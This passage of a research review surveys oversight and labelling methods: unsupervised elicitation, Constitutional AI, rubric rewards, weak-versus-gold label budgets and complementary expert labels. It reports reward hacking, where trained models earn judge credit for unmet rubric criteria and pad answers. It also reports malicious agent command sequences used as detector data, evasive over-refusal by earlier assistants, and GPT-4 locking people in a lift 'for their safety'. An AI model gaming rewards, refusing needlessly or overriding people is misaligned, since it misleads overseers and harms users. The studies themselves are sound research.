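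The revision also tests the case where human labels are scarce. A reward model trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels, by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. A large set of ICM labels can evidently be more useful than a small set of good human labels, provided the model already represents what the labels are about.

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They gave a model pairs of poems and asked only which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about the sun is part of the model's idea of a good poem. Human labels would have revealed the preference. ICM could miss any standard peculiar to one developer or group of users in the same way. In a short post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues say that people still have to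 supply a task description or a set of written principles, because the method gives limited control over the model's behaviour.

### Three harder tests

The usual benchmarks may favour unsupervised methods, because truth is often the most prominent feature in them, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared several methods:

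- Prompting the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with bootstrapped ones.
- Training probes without labels, using CCS or the direction in which activations vary most (PCA).
- Training a probe on gold labels for an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applying it to the hard task.

They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which needs much less compute and has similar accuracy, and they didn't test fine-tuning. Their easy-to-hard method also has to generalise much further than in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which went from easy to hard competition maths, so its failures are weak evidence about evaluators trained on a closely related easy task.

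**Salient features other than truth.** Each GSM8K question came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. In one version, the prompt included a professor's opinion favouring one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less salient to the model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed improving CCS by grouping similar pairs and adjusting each group's activations separately. This made no appreciable difference when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

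Two other datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR contains political claims from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. Civil Comments contains comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method's answers except bootstrapping's matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The easy-to-hard probe failed both tests, even though it had learned from gold labels.

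**Imbalanced training sets.** A developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples and can't balance the training set without labels. Canavan and colleagues used Ctrl-Z, a collection of ten-command sequences from a language model acting as a system administrator. In the malicious sequences, the model downloads and runs dummy malware. Their training data was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

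They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random safe sequence gets a better score than a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87, and the imbalance couldn't affect it because it didn't use the Ctrl-Z training data. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, whereas CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

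Many methods did badly even on balanced data. The team's summary post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to salient features such as length, although the paper describes the safe and malicious sequences as similar in length.

When the GSM8K training set contained only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data. This is expected because, before training, both methods subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and do the same for "No". If every solution is correct, every "Yes" is true and every "No" is false, so this step should also remove the difference between true and false. The same reasoning applies when every solution is incorrect, but in that case both methods did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and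 don't explain it.

**Impossible tasks.** Some questions have no answer that the model could know. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as whether gun ownership should be a fundamental right. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. They measured relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions:

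relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(equal mixture of both)

If the maths and opinion scores have equal averages and variances of 9 and 1, the mixture has a variance of 5 and relative confidence is 4.5/5, or 90%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, relative confidence is 50%. Some methods separated correct from incorrect maths with an AUROC above 0.8, but relative confidence was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method. CCS had learned to distinguish maths from politics, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

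### The two hopes

Unsupervised methods can find several features, and one hope is that truth is among them, even if it isn't the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, whose directions were either random or the main ones found by PCA. In the version without labels, they added probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing group on more than half the examples.

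The other hope is that easy labels can rule out wrong features, while unlabelled hard examples show which features matter in the hard task. One method trains a probe jointly on the CCS loss for hard examples and on gold labels for easy ones. Another relies on both hopes and weights each probe in an ensemble by its AUROC on the easy task. The weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

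These methods sometimes helped. On LIAR, only the PCA ensembles tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning, but they didn't have similar success on Civil Comments. None of the new methods reached 60% relative confidence on the impossible tasks, and none scored above 0.75 on Ctrl-Z with 99% or 100% safe data. With the larger model, the easy-to-hard probe alone therefore did better on Ctrl-Z than any method that combined easy labels with the unlabelled data.

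### Why consistent labels can be wrong

For preference pairs, ICM's consistency rule requires only that one response in each pair wins. A hundred pairs have 2^100 labellings that satisfy it, including the correct one, its reverse, and one that always favours the response a professor agrees with. ICM selects among them using mutual predictability, which favours rules that the pretrained model can easily recognise. Agreeing with the professor is such a rule, so labels based on it could score as well as the correct ones or better.

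*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats ICM and related methods as a search for the set of answers that is most probable as a whole under the pretrained model. In this theory, the supervision is already in the pretrained model, and the method should succeed when that model is a good approximation to the process that produces the correct answers. ICM optimises a variant of the paper's objective, so the proofs don't cover it exactly. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the method avoids a mistake that is common in the pretraining data and fits well with the rest of it. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warn that these methods may fail when some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

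A developer without gold labels can check whether the labels contradict each other, how predictable they are, and whether a second run produces the same ones. Labels that follow a professor would pass all three checks. Good results on GSM8K wouldn't reveal the problem either if truth is the most salient feature in GSM8K but not in the target data. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method failed at this, there might be no sign of it until something went badly wrong.

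If a developer can get gold labels on the target, a small random sample would still expose most large failures. If nobody can judge the target, the developer has to rely on tests like the three above, which can only include misleading features that someone has thought of.

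## Written principles where human labels are missing

Unsupervised elicitation can't find a standard that the pretrained model doesn't already connect with good responses, such as the invented preference for poems about the sun. A developer who can describe the standard can instead write it down and have a language model judge responses by it. SEAM uses written principles this way to improve weak labels, but such principles can also replace human labels for a whole kind of behaviour.

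### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a reward model using 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful responses were, but no human labels for harmlessness. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and had a language model apply them to 182,831 pairs of responses.

The first stage changes how the assistant responds, before any reward model is involved:

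1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app.
2. The same model receives a request, based on a randomly chosen principle, to criticise its answer. It objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer, this time advising against hacking.
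4. The critique and rewrite repeat until there are four revisions.
5. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one of the 16 principles and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as its answer. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the label is a 75% probability that A is better.

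Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both these labels and the human helpfulness labels, then used it for reinforcement learning. Probabilities worked much better as labels than yes-or-no verdicts. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually gave one response a probability close to 100%, and the assistant trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

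For the main comparison, crowdworkers talked to pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn, making more than 18,000 choices. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the assistants trained with written principles less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

However, the labelling standard had changed. The crowdworkers who supplied the older labels had often favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". In the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned one standard and was tested on another, so the result doesn't show that the feedback model judged harm more accurately than people. The change does illustrate a practical advantage of principles, since rewriting a sentence takes much less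 work than collecting new labels.

Bai and colleagues also saw over-optimisation. Assistants trained for too long became harsh with users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

It's less clear how much the exact principles mattered. In the first stage, using more principles didn't improve the revisions' harmlessness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate, but the revisions were generally an improvement. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The model may have relied mostly on a general idea of harm learned in pretraining, which the principles only brought out.

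### Rubrics as rewards

A principle like "choose the less harmful response" applies to any prompt, while a rubric is a checklist for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions, where an answer can be partly right in many ways.

They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and had it write a rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria. It classed each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is

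reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies three of the rubric's criteria to two invented responses.

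| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No, recommends 400 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the patient's acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.3/2.0 = 0.65 | 1.0/2.0 = 0.50 |

Response B gets half marks despite recommending the wrong dose. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a method without fixed weights, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, and it did best overall.

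GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, during training. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%. Using the same generic checklist for every prompt worked less well.

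A further experiment trained on one part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |

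Gunjal and colleagues call even the weakest rubric method significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but here it leads by only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit seems to depend on having reference answers, which are a form of gold label. A better rubric writer can make up some of the difference, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%. The weights mattered little, and in a separate test, removing the importance categories raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

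GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes could score well on both. This problem is less likely to affect the GPQA result because those questions have known answers.

Rubrics can also supplement known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in maths solutions whose final answers are correct.

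### Applying a rubric that training left out

A developer who adds a new principle wants the existing reward model to apply it without new labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) tested reward models on principles supplied at the time of use and found that existing models generalised poorly across them. A reward model trained to follow written principles adapted better to new ones.

In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) controlled which rubrics the model was trained on. They used 500 essays by American school students, which people had scored from 0 to 4 on six rubrics. There were two rubrics for each of three skills, such as logical reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for two skills and tested it on the two for the remaining skill, then repeated this for the other skills. The model could read the new rubrics but never saw scores based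 on them.

They also set aside a fifth of the essays for testing and varied what the model learned about those essays during training:

- With no labels, it never saw the test essays.
- With pseudo-labels, it trained on an earlier model's scores for the test essays on the four familiar rubrics.
- With gold labels, it trained on people's scores for the test essays on the four familiar rubrics.

The main measure is macro F1. For each of the five scores, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that score with how often it gives that score to essays that deserve it. Macro F1 averages the five results, so rare scores count as much as common ones.

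| Model | Macro F1 | Exact score correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 0.222 | 37.2% |
| Llama, no labels | 0.353 | 39.9% |
| Llama, pseudo-labels | 0.376 | 41.2% |
| Llama, gold labels | 0.431 | 47.0% |
| Llama, no labels, with traits | 0.403 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no fine-tuning | 0.410 | 49.2% |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 0.450 | 53.2% |

Training on some rubrics helped with others. The extra gain from pseudo-labels was too small to be statistically significant, but the gain from gold labels was clear. However, the gain from gold labels may not mean that the model got better at applying the new rubrics. A student who writes well probably scores well on most rubrics, so a model that has learned people's scores for an essay on four rubrics can use them to estimate its scores on the other two. That would be useful to a school introducing a new rubric for essays it has already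 marked, but not to a developer whose model has to score new responses.

GPT-4.1 rated every essay on six general traits, such as how clearly the writer states the main point, and Llama learned to predict these ratings together with the score. This raised macro F1 by 0.05 when the test essays had no labels, but did not consistently help when they had gold labels. Nobody checked GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones.

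GPT-5 did best without fine-tuning, but matched the human score only about half the time. The main results don't include a model trained on the target rubrics' own labels, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the rubrics being new and how much from essays being hard to score.

### A few preferences from a new annotator

Some standards are easier to show with examples than to describe in writing. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on choices by many annotators. They then give it a few choices by a new kind of annotator and have it predict that annotator's next choice, without changing its weights.

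Some researchers argue that knowing which option someone chose isn't enough. Suppose we record +1 when an annotator chooses the better of two options and −1 when they choose the worse. If the annotator's true scores for the options differ by 1, then under the Bradley–Terry model they choose the better one 73% of the time, and the average over many choices is 0.46. If the scores differ by 4, the average is 0.96, which is only about twice as large even though the preference is four times as strong. A transformer that combines the examples in a fixed linear way can't correct this distortion for every possible annotator.

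Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when their preference is strong. In a standard model of decision-making, the average decision times for these two gaps are 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2 and 8, which is the correct one-to-four ratio.

Sun, Xu and Wei call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but they prove this only for a transformer with a single simplified layer. The choices do contain enough information, because in the same setting, fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to enough varied choices by one annotator would recover that person's reward function.

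The method was tested with GPT-2, an early language model retrained for this task, on simulated annotators and on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. In the food test, the model saw 16 choices before each prediction. The table gives the accuracy.

| Test | Information | Familiar kinds of annotator | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated | Choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
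| Food | Choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food | Choices and times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times nearly closed the gap between familiar and new annotators in both tests. With only four choices to learn from, the method scored 60.5% for new annotators in the food test, against 58.1% without response times. Neither test used responses from a language model. The time someone takes to compare two long answers depends heavily on their length, and Sun, Xu and Wei acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect. The method also needs some choices by the new annotators, so it reduces the number of labels required but can't be used where there are no annotators.

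### Checking how the model reads a principle

The main objection to written principles is that although people no longer have to label the behaviour, someone still has to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the researchers behind Constitutional AI on this problem. When they tried a single principle about what is good for humanity, they acknowledged that it left the interpretation to the AI system, whose reading presumably depends on its pretraining data.

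In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. Given a rumour of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 decided to lock a couple in the lift for their safety. He, Nadeem and colleagues propose rewriting ambiguous rules and giving models instructions for interpreting them, as legal systems do. Both remedies made a panel of AI judges agree significantly more often on 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations. But judges that agree may share a misreading, just as supervisors can share mistakes about labels.

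Testing a judge's preferences against gold labels also doesn't show whether its reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques written by AI judges with critiques written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time, compared with about 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better-organised one. The human critic preferred the same account because the other contained errors. A judge like this would choose wrongly if the inaccurate account were better organised. The percentages are approximate because Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the judges' critiques, including its own, against the human ones, and may have marked down valid critiques that raised different points.

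Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching human critiques as well as human choices. Since few datasets include critiques, they trained another model to predict this reward where critiques were missing. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for every example.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, provide the most direct evidence on rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected.

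| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore credit for criteria the model hadn't met. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or made a related point instead. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might give credit for discussing a cautious dose when the criterion requires about 150 mEq.

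A better judge reduces misreading but can't enforce a requirement the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including a particular piece of information, so a model could raise its score by adding claims. Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat the leading models' verdicts as ground truth, although on individual criteria these models agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other.

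They also offer a way to detect the first problem without outside judges. The model being trained writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow rubrics it can't see. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it compares the model's behaviour only with the rubric, so it probably won't reveal what the rubric omits.

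Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements.

People may work more efficiently when they check answers against a rubric than when they judge whole answers. A doctor can probably check whether an answer recommends 150 mEq much faster than they can decide which of two long answers is better. Such checks would expose a judge that misreads the criteria. But to find a missing criterion, the doctor would have to assess whole answers without relying on the rubric, so written principles don't remove the need for some gold labels on the target behaviour.

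## Mixed-quality labels and partial answers from experts

Finding what a rubric leaves out takes expert judgement, and so does checking almost any other method for extending limited labels. With a limited budget, a developer can buy a few careful judgements, many cheap ones, or some of each. In 2024, Mallen and Belrose tried to work out the best mixture.

### What to buy with a fixed budget

They priced a gold label at $1 and tried prices of $0.50, $0.10 and $0.01 for a weak label. Only the ratio between the two prices matters. The dollar amounts are hypothetical, and a label on a difficult task could cost far more.

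The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as HellaSwag, where the model judges whether an ending fits the start of a passage. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. The Qwen model had first learned each task from 8,000 gold labels. These don't count towards the budget, so the Qwen model represents a cheap judge who already knows something about the subject.

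The basic method has two stages:

1. Train the strong model on weak labels until its performance on held-back weak labels stops improving.
2. Continue training it on a separate set of gold-labelled examples, and stop in the same way.

The held-back examples do count towards the budget. Mallen and Belrose found that the best way to divide the money depends on how much there is:

- In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer can afford hardly any gold labels, and not even enough weak ones to finish training. Every dollar should go on weak labels.
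- In the mixed regime, there is enough money for weak labels to teach the model most of what they can, but not enough to do the same with gold labels. Further weak labels then add little, so the rest of the money should go on gold ones.
- In the quality-dominant regime, the developer can afford enough gold labels to finish training and should buy only those.

The table shows the best results on three of the tasks with weak labels at $0.10. The last column is for a version of the method that puts two weakly labelled examples before every question.

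| Budget | Share of labels that should be weak | Accuracy, basic method | Accuracy, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | All | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% | 88% |

With $257, a 90% share of weak labels means buying about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 gold labels for $135. With this mix, the strong model got 77% of the test questions right. Judging by the results for other prices, spending the whole $257 on gold labels would have given no more than 63%. Using up to 1,700 weak labels and no gold ones gave 70%. At $1,025, 30% of the labels are weak, but they take only about 4% of the money, so the developer is close to buying only gold labels.

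### Methods that use both kinds of label

The two examples in the prompt improved accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same money, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were weak or gold. They also reduced the mixture's advantage over gold labels alone. With the examples, $257 of gold labels gave 73% accuracy, only 4 points below the mixture, although results with gold labels varied a lot between training runs.

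Another method waits until after the weak stage, then gets gold labels for the examples on which the model's probability is closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it had little effect at other budgets. Training also has to stop while experts label the examples. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) treats such delays as a separate problem from how many labels a budget buys, because online training works less well when labels arrive late.

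The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues found very useful with large students didn't help here. With very small budgets, the best approach was to put a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt without training. This gave 58% for $5, and adding more examples didn't improve the result.

Larger models needed fewer gold labels. On yes-or-no questions from MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 gold labels didn't reliably elicit the relevant knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 gold labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels weren't worth buying at any budget. OpenAI's earlier training may have made the knowledge those questions test unusually easy to elicit. If the trend holds for current models, a developer should need few gold labels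 on subjects where the model already has the knowledge. The trend doesn't show how many are needed to teach a model an unfamiliar standard.

The weak and gold labels covered the same tasks as the test, with only minor differences between training and test questions, so the experiment doesn't show what to do about behaviours with no labels. Mallen and Belrose didn't study accuracies above 99%, because their benchmarks contain too many errors to measure accuracy that high.

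### What later tests add

A commenter on Mallen and Belrose's LessWrong summary of the paper called the work a great first attempt that left the main questions open. The commenter asked for more training methods, a cleaner comparison of model sizes, and tests on preference data from difficult agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. They also suggested using human labellers, in case their mistakes differ from those of a small language model.

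Later studies cover parts of this list. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), trains a router that sends each preference pair to either a person or a language model, and reports better labels as a result.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compares human labels with labels from a language model, which cost less than a hundredth of a cent each. With 1,497 labels of either kind, four classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher when trained on the human labels. Using 11,451 language-model labels, nearly eight times as many, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points but didn't fully make up for their lower quality. The task is narrow, and a language model may make worse mistakes on long responses than on tweets.

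The best mixture also depends on the training method. *RECIPE* (2026) trained models to plan practical tasks, using either human annotations or text that another model had extracted from instructional videos. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation did best with a mixture of the two, while reinforcement learning worked almost as well with the extracted text alone. A model that imitates a faulty plan learns its faults, but reinforcement learning uses the plan only as a starting point and can correct the faults, provided the reward penalises them.

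In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama models learned substantially from scarce data or noisy rewards only if they had first trained on worked reasoning. Further pretraining on the subject strengthened the effect. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) studies text written under unreliable supervision, from language models or from people short of time, and favours improving the labels over training on preferences.

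Even with reliable labels, a developer has to choose which kind to buy. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways to split a budget between example answers, which a model learns to imitate, and preference pairs. With fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, buying only example answers worked best. Above that, the best share to spend on preference pairs often grew with the number of examples. None of these studies measures the best mixture for a reward model that judges long agent tasks.

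### Cheap labels for testing

*Don't Label Twice* (2024) considers a similar question about test labels, where a developer wants to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Developers usually collect several noisy labels for each item and take a majority vote. The paper proves that it is better to spend the same money on one label each for more items. Two reward models that choose between pairs of responses could be compared this way, but this wouldn't remove a bias shared by all the cheap labels.

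A small number of expert ratings can correct such a bias. Suppose a non-expert rater accepts 80% of 1,000 responses. In a random sample of 100 of these responses, the non-expert accepts 82% and an expert accepts 70%. The non-expert's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points too high on that sample, so subtracting 12 points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 68% for all 1,000.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops this idea and works out which items to send to the expensive rater. The savings depend on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how much the expert's ratings vary, and whether the cheap rater is much less reliable on some items than on others. If so, the expert's time is best spent on the items where the cheap rater is less reliable. Weighting several weak supervisors, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, can also improve cheap labels.

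### Experts who can only rule out an answer

Some questions draw on more fields than any one person knows, so no one person can supply gold labels for them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use what each specialist does know. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. A label that rules out one answer is called a complementary label.

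Suppose every question has K possible answers, each from a different expert's field. The method works as follows:

1. For each question, pick one of the K experts at random.
2. Ask whether the answer is the one from their field.
3. If they say yes, the question has a full label. If they say no, record that answer as ruled out.
4. Have the AI system answer the same questions, and count how often it gives the ruled-out answer.

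Let A be the system's accuracy, and let q be how often it gives the ruled-out answer on questions with complementary labels. When the system is right, it never gives the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the expert ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

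This assumes that the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Choosing the expert at random ensures this, as long as the experts answer correctly.

For example, suppose there are four possible answers and 500 complementary labels, and the system gives the ruled-out answer 50 times. Then q is 0.10, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%, without anyone needing to know the right answer to any of the 500 questions.

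The estimate is less precise than one from full labels, because any random error in q is multiplied by K − 1. Its standard error is

(K − 1)√(q(1 − q)/n)

or 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90/500), which is about 4 percentage points. With 500 full labels it would be √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or about 2 points. To match the precision of one full label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels. That is 3.9 in this example, so matching 500 full labels would take about 1,930. With 16 possible answers and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it takes 71.

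In a preference pair, ruling out one response is the same as choosing the other, so complementary labels add nothing to ordinary comparisons. They could be useful for testing a reward model that picks the best of four or more responses.

### Combining full and partial answers

Some experts will say yes, so the procedure also produces full labels. Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of label in two ways. The first is to calculate an accuracy from each kind and take a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard error), so the more precise accuracy gets more weight.

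Suppose 100 full labels give an accuracy of 74%, with a standard error of 4.4 points, and the 500 complementary labels give 70%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The weights are then 46% and 54%, and the combined estimate is 71.8%. Its standard error is about 3 points, lower than for either kind of label alone.

The second way, maximum likelihood, finds the single accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable, which is 71.7% in this example. Yin and colleagues found that the two methods usually gave very similar estimates, and they consider the weighted average more robust.

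They tested the estimates on multiple-choice benchmarks and used the known answers to generate the complementary labels. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano answered the questions in every benchmark except MATH, for which they used GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows averages over three runs, with the typical standard error of a single run after the ± sign. The last column shows the weighted average, which used several complementary labels for each full label.

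| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | 300 full labels | 300 complementary labels | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (120 labels of each kind) | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

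Using both kinds of label gave the smallest standard error on all four benchmarks, but it gave a more accurate estimate than full labels alone on only two of them. The smaller standard errors are stronger evidence for the method, because a single estimate can be accurate by chance.

Yin and colleagues also tried tasks where each answer corresponds to a professional field. In one, a model sorts Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Adding 15 complementary labels for every full one reduced the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.6 points. Here too the researchers generated the labels from known answers, so the study doesn't show how reliably real specialists rule out answers.

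Finally, Yin and colleagues used complementary labels to improve an AI system. Two existing search programs, ADAS and AFlow, have a language model propose ways of organising several model calls, score each design on validation questions and refine the best. When the scores were based only on complementary labels, the resulting designs beat standard hand-made ones on GPQA, MATH and medical abstracts. However, the researchers ran each search with two scores, the raw share of ruled-out answers avoided and the corrected accuracy, and reported the better result. For a fixed number of options, both scores rank designs in the same order, so any difference in results comes from chance or from how the search uses the size of the score. Picking the better result could therefore make the method look a little more effective than it is.

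### When the ruled-out answer isn't random

The formula can give very inaccurate estimates if experts choose which answer to rule out. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time and always makes the same tempting mistake on the other 30%. If experts always rule out the tempting answer, q is 0.30 and the estimate is 1 − 0.90, or 10%. If they always rule out a more obviously wrong answer, q is 0 and the estimate is 100%. More labels would make these estimates look more precise without correcting them.

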